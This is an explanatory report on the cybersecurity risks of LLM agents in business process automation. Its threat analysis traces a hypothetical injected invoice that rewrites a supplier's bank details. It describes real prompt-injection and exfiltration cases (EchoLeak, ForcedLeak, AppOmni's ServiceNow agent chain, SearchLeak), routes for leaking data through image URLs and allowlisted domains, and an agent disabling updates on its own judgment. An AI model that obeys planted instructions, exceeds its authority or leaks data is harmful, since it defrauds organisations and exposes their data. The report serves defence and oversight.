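# Cybersecurity risks of combining AI with business process automation, and the controls against them

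## What changes when an AI model is added to an automated business process?

Business process automation is software that carries out a routine business procedure, such as paying an invoice, with little or no human work. Companies and governments have used it for decades to move data between systems, fill in forms and send standard messages. For most of that time, it followed steps that programmers fixed in advance. Organisations now add AI models to these procedures because a model can process a letter or an invoice in a layout that no programmer planned for. This creates a security problem because the model reads text that outsiders wrote, and the software around it can change the organisation's records and move its money.

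Much of the older automation is robotic process automation (RPA), in which scripts called bots operate existing applications through their screens, following steps fixed in advance. A bot might sign in to one application, copy a figure, paste it into another and submit it. To sign in, it needs a service account, which is an account for software rather than a person. Other automations bypass the screens and use an integration, a standing connection that lets one system read from or act in another. An integration often connects using an access token, a credential that lets its holder use a system within stated permissions. Many services issue these tokens through a standard called OAuth, and most such tokens work for anyone who has a copy.

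A large language model (LLM) is an AI model that produces text by predicting what comes next in the text it is given. On its own it can only return text. It becomes part of an agent when software lets it choose the next step and carry that step out with tools, which are functions the agent can call, such as reading a mailbox or changing a supplier record. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US government's standards institute, NIST, defines an agent similarly, as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding" software that equips it with tools for discretionary actions. The actions are discretionary because the agent chooses among the steps its developer made available, whereas a bot follows steps its developer fixed in advance.

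A system's attack surface is every point where an attacker can put something in or get something out. Prompt injection means placing text where an LLM will read it so that the model follows the attacker's instructions. The injection is indirect when the text arrives in data the system processes, such as an invoice. NIST uses the term "agent hijacking" for indirect injection that makes an agent take harmful actions.

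### One invoice workflow, built three ways

To illustrate the differences, this section uses an invented company that receives 2,000 invoices a month by email, about 95 each working day. Outside text reaches its accounts-payable department through emails, their attachments, a form that suppliers use to register and update their details, and web pages that staff consult to check on suppliers. The department's work consists of reading the mailbox, reading supplier records, changing suppliers' bank details, scheduling payments, sending emails and searching the company's shared files.

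Suppose the company first automates with a fixed script. The script checks the mailbox on a timer and copies the supplier number, invoice number and amount from fixed positions in each PDF, since every supplier must use the same template. It looks up the supplier, compares the amount with the open order on the record, schedules a payment to the bank account on file and sends a standard receipt to the sender. The script does not handle changes to bank details. If a supplier enters new ones on the form, a clerk phones the supplier before typing them in. An outsider therefore controls only the three copied values and the address that gets the receipt. A sentence in the email asking for payment to a different account has no effect, because the script does not look for requests. At worst, an invoice alone can make the company pay a false or inflated bill to an account it already knows, which is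 useful mainly to a dishonest supplier.

Scripts still had serious risks, and most of them came from the accounts the scripts used. *Robotic Process Automation (RPA) Security* (2023), the US General Services Administration's bot security guide, describes bots that run under an employee's own login. Their passwords are kept on the hard drive in a Windows password store that any program running as that employee can open. Bots that run unattended get separate accounts, but several automations may share one if they need the same permissions. *The Risky Business of Bots*, an article from the IT auditors' association ISACA, lists generic usernames, shared bot passwords and unnecessarily high access as the most common pitfalls, but gives no counts.

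*GSA Should Strengthen the Security of Its Robotic Process Automation Program* (2024), an audit by the GSA Office of Inspector General, reports that the agency had 119 active bots and 24 retired ones by December 2022. Agency policy allowed 14 days to withdraw unneeded access, but the agency missed that deadline for 55 of the 56 employees assigned to run the retired bots. In one case, seven people kept access for almost ten months to a bot that had handled social security numbers. The programme had also never built the monitoring that policy required to raise an alert if a bot read or moved more data than it should. The agency removed that requirement from the policy in February 2023. These failures did not involve AI, but an AI model added to such a programme would have operated under the same weak controls.

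In the second version, the invented company replaces the template with a machine-learning model but keeps the same script. The model reads an invoice in any layout and returns the supplier, the invoice number and the amount, and the script does the rest as before. An outsider can now affect how the model interprets the page, but the answer must still fit into three fields, and the model cannot trigger any step that isn't in the script. Misread documents were a common problem long before LLMs, and the worst outcome here is a wrong value in one of those fields. The company could then pay too much, if the check against the order lets the amount through, or pay the wrong supplier.

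An attacker can also cause these errors. Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, showed that the text software extracts from a PDF can differ from the page a person sees, and they name external invoices among the documents an attacker could use. They catalogued 25 kinds of mismatch and tested seven commercial LLM services. Every service was vulnerable to at least 12, and the worst to 21. The test documents contained false statements but no instructions, so the result is relevant even to a model that only extracts fields. A model that ignored all instructions in a document would still return the wrong amount, and a clerk who opened the PDF to check would see nothing wrong on the page. Software that reads the page as an image is designed to avoid the problem, but Liu and Ming found one commercial web product in which that protection worked only some of the time.

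The risk also depends heavily on which fields the script acts on. The invented extractor never supplies a bank account number, but *A2AS* (2025), a proposal for protecting agents at run time, describes an assistant that does. Text hidden in a normal-looking invoice makes the assistant replace the supplier's account number with the attacker's, and the extracted data is then used to schedule the payment. This scenario is hypothetical, but the same attack could work on a script with fixed steps if it took the account number from the extracted data.

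The third version is an agent. The company gives an LLM a general instruction to get valid invoices paid on time and settle suppliers' queries, and hands it all six operations as tools under one service account. An agent is appealing because it can handle exceptions, such as an invoice with no order number, a supplier that has changed banks, or a credit note saved in the wrong folder. It can search, ask, correct and pay without a clerk. Because the agent decides what to do next, an outsider's text can affect which step it takes as well as the values that go into that step. In the worst case, the agent changes a real supplier's bank details to the attacker's and then pays that supplier's genuine invoices, which match genuine orders, into the wrong account until the supplier complains. It could also search the shared files and email what it finds to a stranger, which is exfiltration, the unauthorised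 transfer of data out of an organisation.

The service account has permission for every one of those actions. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) treats this as a basic difference between agents and chatbots. A chatbot takes one input and gives one output, and a filter can check each. An agent can cause harm through a combination of authorised actions, none of which looks wrong on its own.

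The invented agent has more power than at least one real product needs. Microsoft's Payables Agent, described in *Payables Agent overview*, watches a mailbox, reads PDF invoices and works through the accounting program's screens much as an employee would. Microsoft says its steps "aren't hardcoded", so it is an agent by the definition above. According to Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent*, however, it creates only drafts and can't pay anyone on its own. It works under its own user identity, and a person must approve any new supplier. The program blocks a newly created supplier until someone lifts the block. Microsoft also advises customers to keep the monitored mailbox internal and not give suppliers the address, so that an employee sees each invoice first and can spot fraud. This removes a stranger's direct route to the agent, but someone has to forward the mail. Microsoft reports testing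 the product with malicious invoice content but gives no results.

### Why the attack surface grows

The hypothetical agent has four channels and six tools, so it has up to 4 × 6 = 24 paths from outside text to an action. The script had only the three paths its author wrote. The extractor has the same three because the script behind it did not change, but more can go wrong along them.

| Outside text arrives in | Read mailbox | Read supplier records | Change bank details | Schedule payment | Send email | Search shared files |
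|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | agent | agent | agent | agent | all three versions | agent |
| Attachment | agent | all three versions | agent | all three versions | agent | agent |
| Supplier form | agent | agent | agent | agent | agent | agent |
| Web page | agent | agent | agent | agent | agent | agent |

The number of paths is the number of channels multiplied by the number of tools. A seventh tool would therefore add four paths and a fifth channel would add six, even if the person who connected it had only one use in mind. That person may not notice the extra paths, because nobody has to define them. A script could pass data from the supplier form to the shared files only if someone programmed it to, whereas an agent can do so unless someone deliberately prevents it.

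Twenty-four is a rough figure. It includes many paths that are harmless by themselves, such as a web page that causes the agent to reread its mailbox. It also counts only single actions, while the worst outcomes need two. There are 4 × 6 × 5 = 120 ways to go from one channel through two different tools in order, including "email, change bank details, schedule payment". The company's own records also contain outsiders' words, in old attachments on the shared drive or in the notes field of a supplier record, so when the agent searches the files it may retrieve text that a stranger sent months ago. Counting stored text as a fifth channel gives 30 single-action paths.

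Cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom write in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) that each component of an agent system, such as a tool, an outside data source or the agent's memory, widens the attack surface. In the opinion article *AI agents are exposing a security gap*, RK (2026) goes further, arguing that the model is rarely the weak point and that these risks would persist with a better one. The invented workflow supports part of this argument, because the same LLM could redirect a supplier's payments as an agent but not as an extractor. The surrounding software therefore determines how large the loss could be. However, how often an attack succeeds still depends partly on how readily the model follows planted text, and RK offers no data on that.

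### Who attacks, and what they want

In business email compromise, a fraudster poses by email as a supplier or a manager and persuades an employee to divert a payment. The clerk's telephone call in the scripted version is there to stop this. IC3, the FBI's centre for internet crime complaints, puts losses from this fraud at $3 billion in 2025, second only to investment fraud. That figure measures fraud against people, not attacks on agents, but it shows why software that can change bank details without the call would interest the same criminals.

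Chu describes an attacker by position, knowledge, goal and persistence, which fits the invented company well. The basic attacker is outside the company, has no password and cannot see the model or its instructions. They can write an email, attach a PDF, fill in the supplier form or publish a web page, then watch what comes back and try again. An attacker who has broken into a real supplier's mailbox is also outside the company but much better placed, because the address and past correspondence are genuine.

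Some attackers, such as employees in other departments, have legitimate but limited access. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an insider who asks a software-updating agent to install a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its account has permission to do so, even though the insider does not. Security engineers call this a confused deputy, a privileged program tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them.

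Other attacks come through a software supplier. In another of the agencies' hypothetical cases, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool connected to the agent and uses the agent's privileges to alter contracts and approve payments, without needing a deceptive invoice.

Chu divides attack goals into the traditional categories of confidentiality, integrity and availability. In accounts payable, integrity matters most, because a false entry in the right field can misdirect a payment. Confidentiality covers the contracts, prices and bank details that the agent can read. Availability matters less, although a flood of junk invoices could delay the real ones. Persistence matters more than it might seem to, because a single email can change the account number in a supplier's record, and every later payment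 to that supplier then goes to the new account without further effort by the attacker.

### Mistakes without an attacker

An agent can also pay the wrong account without being attacked. NIST distinguishes adversarial attacks, which include indirect prompt injection and the corruption of training data, from models with deliberately planted backdoors and from harm caused by models that nobody has compromised. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give an example of the last kind, in which an agent told to maximise a system's uptime disables security updates because they require a restart. In the invented company, the agent might confuse two suppliers with nearly the same name and enter one supplier's genuine change of bank details on the other's record.

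Even without AI, speed makes an automated process's mistakes more damaging. The GSA Office of Inspector General warned that an ordinary bot could delete or overwrite thousands of records before anyone noticed. A script's mistakes tend to repeat in the same way, which makes them easier to find, but an AI agent's mistakes may vary because its steps can differ from one invoice to the next.

The distinction matters most when someone estimates risk from test results, because a low error rate on ordinary invoices gives little reassurance about hostile ones. If the agent mishandled 1% of honest invoices (an invented figure), it would make 20 errors in a month of 2,000 invoices. Those errors would be scattered among suppliers who will mostly ask about missing payments or return money they should not have received. An attacker who finds wording that works once, however, will send it again and will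 choose the supplier with the largest monthly bill.

The controls also differ, because a filter that looks for planted instructions won't help when the agent misunderstands a genuine email. Removing the agent's tool for changing bank details prevents the loss in both cases, but the company must then pay a clerk to make those telephone calls again.

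## How can text in an email, form or ticket take control of an automated agent?

Whenever an agent has to choose a step, the software around its LLM assembles a prompt, the complete text the model receives. For the invented company's accounts-payable agent, the prompt would contain the standing instructions, descriptions of the six tools, the supplier's email, the text of the attached invoice and the results of any tools the agent had already used. The software splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then predicts one token at a time until it has produced a reply or a request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, the software carries out the request, adds the result to the prompt and runs the model again.

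Prompt injection works because the model receives the company's instructions and a stranger's text, such as a sentence in a PDF, as a single sequence, and every part of that sequence can affect its prediction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), states that current models "simply do not enforce a security boundary between instructions and data".

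Developers' software labels each part of the prompt as coming from the company, a user or a tool, and AI companies train models to give tool results less authority than users' requests. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, investigated why the labels often fail. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different labels and trained a simple classifier to recognise the label from the model's internal activity. Since the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of the label. They then tested it on text written like a user's request but labelled as coming from a tool. In three models, the classifier gave a 79% to 88% probability that the text came from a user, so style had largely overridden the label.

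This confusion also predicted which attacks worked. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate was 2% when the confusion was lowest and 70% when it was highest. That is a correlation, but Ye and colleagues also tested the effect of style directly, using planted text that imitated a model's own reasoning. When they reworded the text to keep its argument but remove that style, its success rate fell from 61% to 10%. The models they attacked date from 2025, and the percentages may differ for newer ones.

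In direct injection, the attacker is the user and types the instructions into the system. In an example from a January 2026 Microsoft post, a visitor to a company's public support chatbot asks it questions to find out what tools and data it has, then extracts customer records. In indirect injection, the attacker needs no access to the system, because the instructions are hidden in content it processes. In David C's example, a recruiter's software asks an LLM to score whether each CV meets the requirements for a job. One candidate hides a sentence in the CV telling the model to disregard that task and approve the candidate for interview, and the recruiter's software passes it to the model. Indirect injection is the bigger concern in business process automation because these processes usually exist to handle outsiders' documents.

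### Why SQL injection has a fix

Many security engineers first met this kind of problem in databases. Programs send commands to most business databases in a language called SQL, and a carelessly written program builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed on a web form. If an attacker types characters that end the value and begin a new command, the database runs that command too, which can let the attacker read or alter the entire database.

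The fix for SQL injection is a parameterised query. The program sends the database a command with a blank in it and supplies the visitor's text separately. The database interprets the command before filling the blank, so it treats the text only as a value, whatever the text says. This completely prevents SQL injection in every query that uses it, but programmers still have to use it. David C recalls that a decade of breaches passed before better defaults made SQL injection rare on websites. Malwarebytes, a security software company, notes that such attacks still occur 27 years after the first documented one in 1998.

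An LLM prompt has no equivalent of the blank. The supplier's email has to influence the model's prediction, or the agent couldn't answer it. Developers can mark the email as data, train the model to favour the company's instructions, or scan for suspicious wording. David C accepts that some of these measures make attacks harder. But each is an attempt to add a distinction between instructions and data that isn't part of how the model works. A list of forbidden phrases is especially weak because an attacker can reword a request endlessly.

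David C suggests treating the LLM as a confused deputy, a privileged program that someone tricks into misusing its privileges. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true" story about a compiler, a program that translates source code into runnable software. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in that directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

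Hardy traced the failure to the compiler's two sources of authority. The compiler wrote the statistics on its own authority and the debugging output on the user's, but it could not specify which one the operating system should apply. Hardy's solution was a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. Users would give the compiler a capability for the output file, but they could not give it one for the billing file unless they had the right to write to that file.

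That repair worked because the compiler wrote its two files in separate operations, and a programmer could attach the right authority to each. An LLM uses the company's instructions and the stranger's email together in a single prediction, which is why David C calls it an "inherently confusable deputy". He advises organisations to plan for the remaining risk. An LLM may be a poor choice for a system that can't tolerate that risk.

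### What the argument proves about the model

David C writes in one passage that it is "very possible" that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection, and in another says without qualification that the risk can't be mitigated. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) offers a proof of this for one broad class of models, those that process trusted and untrusted text through the same internal representation.

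Their security property concerns decisions such as whether to refuse a request or use a tool. If two pieces of outside text mean the same thing, the model must make the same decision for both, whatever the wording or encoding. The argument that no such model can guarantee this has three parts. To begin with, a model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a word like "should" gets the same embedding in an instruction as in an invoice. Even the best possible test for where a piece of text came from therefore makes some errors. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, its error rate is

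½ × (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 when the two kinds of text look identical inside the model to 1 when they never overlap. With an invented value of 0.98, the best test would still be wrong 1% of the time. Next, the model's attention mechanism, which combines information from different parts of the prompt, mixes outside text into the calculation that produces the decision. Finally, training covers a finite number of examples, while an attacker can disguise a request in unlimited ways.

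The proof has three limits. First, Pant and colleagues assume that trusted and untrusted text overlap in the model's later layers, where a word's representation depends on its context. Measurements by Ye and colleagues make that plausible, but a different model could have less overlap. Second, the proof rules out a guarantee but doesn't show how often attacks succeed. It would hold even if an attack worked only once in a million attempts. Third, a model could have the property and still be unsafe for accounts payable. The property allows the meaning of outside text to affect decisions, so a model that consistently obeyed every stranger's plainly worded request to change a bank account would satisfy it.

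*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves a similar limit for software that rewrites prompts before they reach the model. If the software gives similar prompts similar rewrites and leaves every safe prompt unchanged, it cannot make every output safe. Safe prompts can come ever closer to the edge of danger, and because the software leaves them all unchanged, it must also leave the prompt exactly on that edge unchanged. However, the prompt that gets through is a borderline one, and the proof doesn't cover changes to the model itself or filters that abruptly block some prompts, since these filters can treat similar prompts very differently.

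*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) makes one such change by applying a fixed rotation to the embeddings of data tokens, so that the same word has one embedding in an instruction and another in a document. Models trained this way separated instructions from data much better and resisted more attacks on prompt-injection benchmarks, with no loss of performance and no special safety training. The lack of an internal distinction between instructions and data is therefore partly a design choice that developers could change. Unlike a parameterised query, however, the method doesn't guarantee that the model won't follow instructions in the data. It also depends on the application correctly labelling which text is data.

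### What it leaves open for the surrounding system

An LLM cannot change a bank account by itself. It produces a request, which conventional software then carries out or rejects. That software can apply fixed rules that no wording in an email will alter, such as refusing any payment to an account that isn't on the supplier's record. David C recommends safeguards of this kind over attempts to keep hostile text away from the model. Pant and colleagues explicitly exclude systems in which an external mechanism authorises the tools, so a proof that the model is confusable does not establish that the whole workflow is insecure.

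However, fixed rules can't show from a request alone whether a supplier really changed banks. If the agent's job includes updating bank details when a supplier asks, a fraudulent update passes the same checks as a real one because the supplier number exists, the account number is valid and the service account has permission. A rule can still forbid the update or require evidence from another source.

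David C relays a principle from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that an LLM's privileges should drop to those of the party whose text it is processing. This resembles Hardy's idea that the compiler should use the user's authority for the user's file. A stranger is not allowed to alter supplier records, so an agent reading a stranger's email should not be able to either. Taken literally, the principle would also stop an agent processing a supplier's text from scheduling payments, since suppliers are not allowed to do that. The payment would need authority from some other source, such as a fixed check against an order that an employee placed.

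### Triggers, stored text and shared memory

A person who asks a chatbot to summarise an email may notice a strange answer, but in an automated workflow the email itself can start the agent with nobody watching. Microsoft's *Event trigger overview* describes this process for Copilot Studio, its product for building agents. When an event occurs, such as a new file or a changed database row, a trigger sends the agent a message containing the event's content and instructions for handling it. For a changed row, the default instruction is to use the content. Because no user is present, the agent must use its builder's credentials for every trigger and action that needs a sign-in. An outsider without an account can therefore set off actions under an employee's authority. Before builders publish such an agent, Microsoft warns them that people may reach data they shouldn't.

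A Microsoft training course teaches people to build a hiring agent that detects emailed résumés, processes the attachments and stores the data automatically. David C's CV example closely fits this design.

Microsoft's January 2026 post also describes a finance agent that processes everything sent to an invoice mailbox. It can create or update payment records, email the sender a confirmation and consult a company finance policy. Its instructions restrict it to invoices and basic finance questions. An attacker sends an apparent invoice containing hidden instructions, and the agent adds steps to its plan to search for unrelated sensitive information and email the results to the attacker. Both steps use tools the agent has for legitimate reasons. Microsoft presents this as a scenario and uses it to promote a security product that checks each tool request before the agent carries it out.

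*Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) reports that the security company Zenity built a replica of a customer-service agent that Microsoft had showcased, and that one email made the replica reply to the attacker with customer data. The article expresses distrust of overhyped vendor research but treats this case as serious because Microsoft's security team did.

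Planted text can take effect long after it arrives. In another of Microsoft's scenarios, an employee inserts instructions into a shared document that they are allowed to edit. When an agent later summarises the document for someone else, it opens a file of transactions that the employee cannot access and tries to email the contents outside the company. The attacker needed only permission to write somewhere the agent would eventually look. Support tickets and calendar entries could also carry such instructions.

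Memory can extend the delay further. Some agents save notes from one session for use in later ones. Chu writes that a malicious document that an agent retrieves during a routine web search can corrupt those notes and affect an unrelated task weeks later. By then the document may no longer be in the prompt, so inspecting the current input would not reveal the cause. Chu cites the MINJA attack, which planted false memories through ordinary queries in 98.2% of attempts, although that rate does not measure how often the memories caused harm. None of the benchmarks in Chu's survey tests attacks that persist across sessions, so published success rates largely omit this risk.

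Planted instructions can also pass from one agent to another. If an agent summarises a supplier's email for a second agent, the summary may still contain the instructions. The second agent then receives them from another agent instead of the supplier, and its software may label the message as internal.

### When a weak agent recruits a stronger one

AppOmni, which sells security monitoring for business software, demonstrated such a chain in 2025 on ServiceNow, a platform many organisations use for IT tickets and other internal requests. It called the technique second-order prompt injection. An attacker plants text in a record, a harmless agent reads the record during its normal work, and the text causes that agent to call on a more powerful one.

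ServiceNow's AI product, Now Assist, lets agents find and call on each other when one cannot finish a task alone. This requires three settings, all of which were on by default: the available LLMs supported agent discovery, the platform grouped agents deployed to the same chat channel into one team, and it marked each agent as discoverable when published. A background component called the orchestrator searched the team for an agent that could do the job. AppOmni says most users, and even administrators, don't realize this component exists.

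For the test, AppOmni deployed two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents to a channel that only an administrator could use. One could read and categorise IT tickets, and the other could read, create and update records. AppOmni then created a user who could submit tickets but not read other people's, and this user put instructions in the description of a new ticket. When the administrator asked the first agent to deal with the ticket, it recruited the second, which read a confidential ticket and copied its contents into the new one, where the low-privileged user could read them. ServiceNow's prompt-injection protection was on throughout. In other tests, AppOmni got agents to give a malicious user the administrator role and to email information outside the organisation.

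The agents ran with the privileges of the administrator who started the conversation, not those of the person who wrote the ticket. ServiceNow's access rules worked correctly at every step, because the administrator was entitled to read both tickets. This is Hardy's problem with an extra step, because the ticket-reading agent could use the tools of any agent on its team. Limiting that agent's own tools therefore gave no protection.

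ServiceNow told AppOmni that the behaviour was intended and updated its documentation to explain the settings. Aaron Costello, who found the problem at AppOmni, also described it as expected behaviour under certain default options, saying "it isn't a bug in the AI" (The Hacker News, 2025). CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation* also reports that the company confirmed the design was intentional, though the article is mainly about a separate flaw that ServiceNow did patch. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue of agent products, lists the finding as risk research, not as an incident.

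AppOmni recommends dividing agents into separate teams by task, so that a deceived agent can reach only the few tools its task requires. It also recommends monitoring for agents that stray from their original task and running powerful tools in supervised mode, where a person reviews each action before it runs. A ServiceNow setting can force supervised tools to run without review. It is off by default, so administrators need only check that nobody has turned it on.

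ServiceNow has since changed how much authority an agent inherits. Chen, a ServiceNow employee, writes that a December 2025 release made "role masking" a required setting for agents that run with the invoking user's permissions. ServiceNow's *Role masking for AI agents* explains that such an agent gets only those of the user's roles that are also on an approved list. If an administrator holds 20 roles and the list contains three of them, the agent runs with three. Administrators can still switch the requirement off for a particular agent by allowing all roles, which ServiceNow's *Define security controls for an AI agent* advises against. Masking also doesn't apply to agents that run under dedicated accounts.

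Role masking would probably have prevented AppOmni's agents from making someone an administrator, since an agent that manages tickets does not need that power. It might not have prevented the theft of the confidential ticket, because that attack required only permission to read and update tickets, which an agent with that job needs.

### One injected invoice, from email to payment

The same mechanisms could combine in the hypothetical accounts-payable workflow. Suppose an attacker knows the name of a regular supplier and emails the company a PDF that looks like an ordinary invoice from that supplier.

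1. The email arrives and a trigger starts the agent. The PDF contains text that a person would not see on the page, which presents a change to the supplier's bank details as a routine part of processing the invoice. No clerk has opened the file.
2. The software extracts all the text, including the hidden part, and adds it to a prompt that already holds the company's instructions and the list of tools.
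3. The model predicts the next step. Normally it would look up the supplier and compare the invoice with the order. If the planted text succeeds, the model also requests a change of bank details. If it fails, the attacker can reword it and send another invoice.
4. The software receives a correctly formed request with a real supplier number and a valid account number. It checks whether the service account may change supplier records, finds that it may, and makes the change. The attacker has no account on the system and has now used the agent's.
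5. The agent checks the invoice, finds no matching order and declines to pay it. The attacker loses nothing by this, because the false account number is already on the supplier's record.
6. Two weeks later the real supplier sends a real invoice. It matches an order, so the agent reads the account number from the record and schedules the payment. Nothing in this second prompt is an instruction from the attacker, and a scan of the email and PDF would find nothing wrong.

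The company might try to prevent this by using one agent to read invoices and another to maintain supplier records. AppOmni's test suggests that this would achieve little if the invoice agent could freely ask the other for help. The request to change the account would still come from the attacker's PDF, but the second agent would receive it as a message from inside the company. Separating the agents would protect the supplier's record only if the second agent's software refused bank changes requested by the invoice agent and required confirmation from a source the attacker didn't control, such as the clerk's phone call to the supplier.

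## How does data leave through connected systems, and can the exits be closed?

An attacker who can steer an agent may use it to steal the company's information rather than its money. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025), the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", writes that three capabilities together make this theft possible: access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker can influence, and a way to send data out. He advises people who connect tools to an agent never to combine all three.

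An outsider can steal data through an agent only if the agent has access to private data, reads text from outsiders, and can send data out of the company. Without private data there is nothing worth stealing, and without outsiders' text there is nowhere to plant an instruction. An agent that can't send data out may follow the instruction and collect the files, but the files stay inside the company. Removing any one of these capabilities therefore prevents the theft even if the model follows every planted instruction. A filter has to recognise each attack, and Willison calls a 95% catch rate "very much a failing grade" in web security.

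But the capability has to be missing from the whole workflow, not just from one agent. In AppOmni's ServiceNow test, the agent that read the planted ticket recruited another agent that had the capabilities it lacked.

The invented accounts-payable agent has all three capabilities. It has to read outside text, because invoices are outside text, and it needs supplier records to check them. The company can therefore only restrict the agent's ability to send data out. Willison lists 17 products in which researchers found this kind of leak, starting with ChatGPT in April 2023, and reports that vendors fixed almost all of the leaks promptly, usually by blocking the route the data took.

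Blocking that route does not prevent a fraudulent payment. The injected invoice described earlier needed only outside text and permission to change a supplier's record, and no private data had to leave the company. Salesforce's *Security Advisories* report that in August 2025 the company made its standard agents ask a person before they cancel an order, reset a password or take certain other actions, to reduce the risk of this kind of harm from prompt injection. The trifecta is also irrelevant to a thief with a stolen integration token, who can query the data without using a model.

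### The exits in a business workflow

An image is the least obvious way for data to leave. When a chat window shows an image stored elsewhere, the browser requests it from the server named in the image's address, and that server can log the whole address. Suppose an injected instruction makes the model write the address of an image on the attacker's server, with a supplier's account number at the end. The attacker's server receives the number as soon as the reply appears on screen, even if no image exists. A link can carry data in the same way, but someone has to click it unless the chat program automatically fetches a preview.

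Outgoing email is a more obvious exit, and it can leak data even when the agent may write only to its own user. *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) describes a Microsoft agent that could email its user without approval. The emails could contain images hosted on outside servers, so data left when the user opened a message. That data could include download links that needed no further sign-in. PromptArmor, which sells AI security monitoring, states in the original report, also titled *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, that the attack had a high success rate against leading models, including Claude Opus 4.7.

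A tool that opens web pages can leak data through the addresses it requests. Everything an agent sends to an outside service, whether a search query or an uploaded file, leaves the company. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* demonstrates an attack in which an Anthropic agent uploaded a user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account.

An agent can also leak data without sending the attacker a message, by writing it somewhere the attacker can read. Willison gives the example of a tool for the code-hosting site GitHub that could read a public issue filed by a stranger, then read private code, and then publish what it found in a proposed code change. AppOmni's low-privileged user collected the confidential ticket in much the same way.

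Data can leave through more than the email tool, the only obvious exit among the invented agent's six tools. A bank payment carries a short reference that the recipient sees on a statement. If the supplier form displays the details on file, anyone who can sign in as the supplier can read what the agent writes in those fields. Clerks also read the agent's replies in a browser that loads images, and the web address of an image can carry data to an outside server.

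### EchoLeak: an email that nobody had to click

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software, answers an employee's questions by searching that employee's emails and files and adding what it finds to the prompt. In January 2025, Aim Security's research team, Aim Labs, found that a stranger's email could make Copilot leak internal data, even though Copilot couldn't send email on its own. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack as a series of safeguards that failed one after another.

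A classifier screened incoming text for injected prompts, but the attacker's email got past it by reading like an ordinary request to a human colleague. The separation between outside and internal content failed next. When the employee later asked Copilot about an internal matter, it retrieved the attacker's email along with confidential material and put both into one prompt. The email's hidden instructions told the model to put the most sensitive details into a web address in its answer and not to mention the email.

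Copilot also had a filter that removed outside links from its answers. The filter recognised links with the address directly after the link text, but missed a variant that puts the address on a separate line. The employee would still have had to click the link, so the attacker asked for an image in that format, which the browser tried to load automatically.

The last safeguard was the page's Content Security Policy, a list of the domains from which the browser may load the page's content. The attacker's server wasn't on the list, but the list did include a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address it received. The browser sent the request to the Teams service, which passed it on to the attacker's server with the data inside.

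The flaw is officially recorded as CVE-2025-32711, with a score of 9.3 out of 10 on CVSS, the industry's standard severity scale, according to Lutra Security's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025). Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, before Aim Labs published the details on 11 June, and said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited it. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection causing real data theft from a production system. That seems too strong, since only researchers are known to have carried out the attack, and Willison's list includes demonstrations on live products from two years earlier. EchoLeak was new in that the victim didn't have to click anything.

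### ForcedLeak: a web form and a $5 domain

Agentforce is a platform for building agents on Salesforce's customer database. Many companies also use Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature, which puts a form on a public website and stores each submission as a "lead", a record of a possible customer. Noma Security, a company that sells protection for AI agents, showed that a stranger could use this form to steal other leads' details. *ForcedLeak* (Nytro, 2025) reproduces Noma's report.

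Noma first checked whether Agentforce would stay on its subject by asking what colour red and yellow make, and it answered "Orange". Noma treats this as a missing boundary, although an agent that refused questions about colours might still have followed an instruction about leads. The form's name and company fields held 40 to 80 characters, but its description field held 42,000, which left ample room for instructions.

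Later, an employee asked the agent to look at the new lead, and the agent acted on the stored text. The text included a request for the email addresses of all the leads, which the agent could access even though the employee had asked about only one person. The employee request Noma chose helped the attack, because it included instructions to answer the lead's questions and draft an email with the results. A sales team might well write such a request, but the test doesn't show how often the attack would have failed with a more cautious one.

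The last instruction in the text was to include an image whose URL contained the list of email addresses. Salesforce's Content Security Policy should have blocked the image, but one of the domains it permitted had expired, and the researchers bought that domain for $5 (The Hacker News, 2025). The browser then sent the email addresses to a server that the policy classed as trusted.

Noma gives ForcedLeak a CVSS score of 9.4. It reported the flaw to Salesforce on 28 July 2025, and Salesforce acknowledged it three days later. Salesforce began enforcing a list of trusted web addresses for its agents on 8 September, according to Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users. Noma disclosed the flaw publicly on 25 September. Salesforce also took back the expired domain, according to SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft*. The published accounts describe a proof of concept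 and mention no theft from a real customer.

### SearchLeak: the same kind of relay a year later

In June 2026 the security company Varonis described another leak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, in its search page. The attacker sends an employee a link to that page on Microsoft's real domain, so a filter that looks for suspicious domains is unlikely to block it. *SearchLeak* (2026) identifies three weaknesses, and the attack needed all three.

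The link ended with a search query, which Copilot treated as instructions. A click was enough to make Copilot search the victim's mailbox and put an email's subject line into an image address. Subject lines can be valuable because many services put one-time security codes in them.

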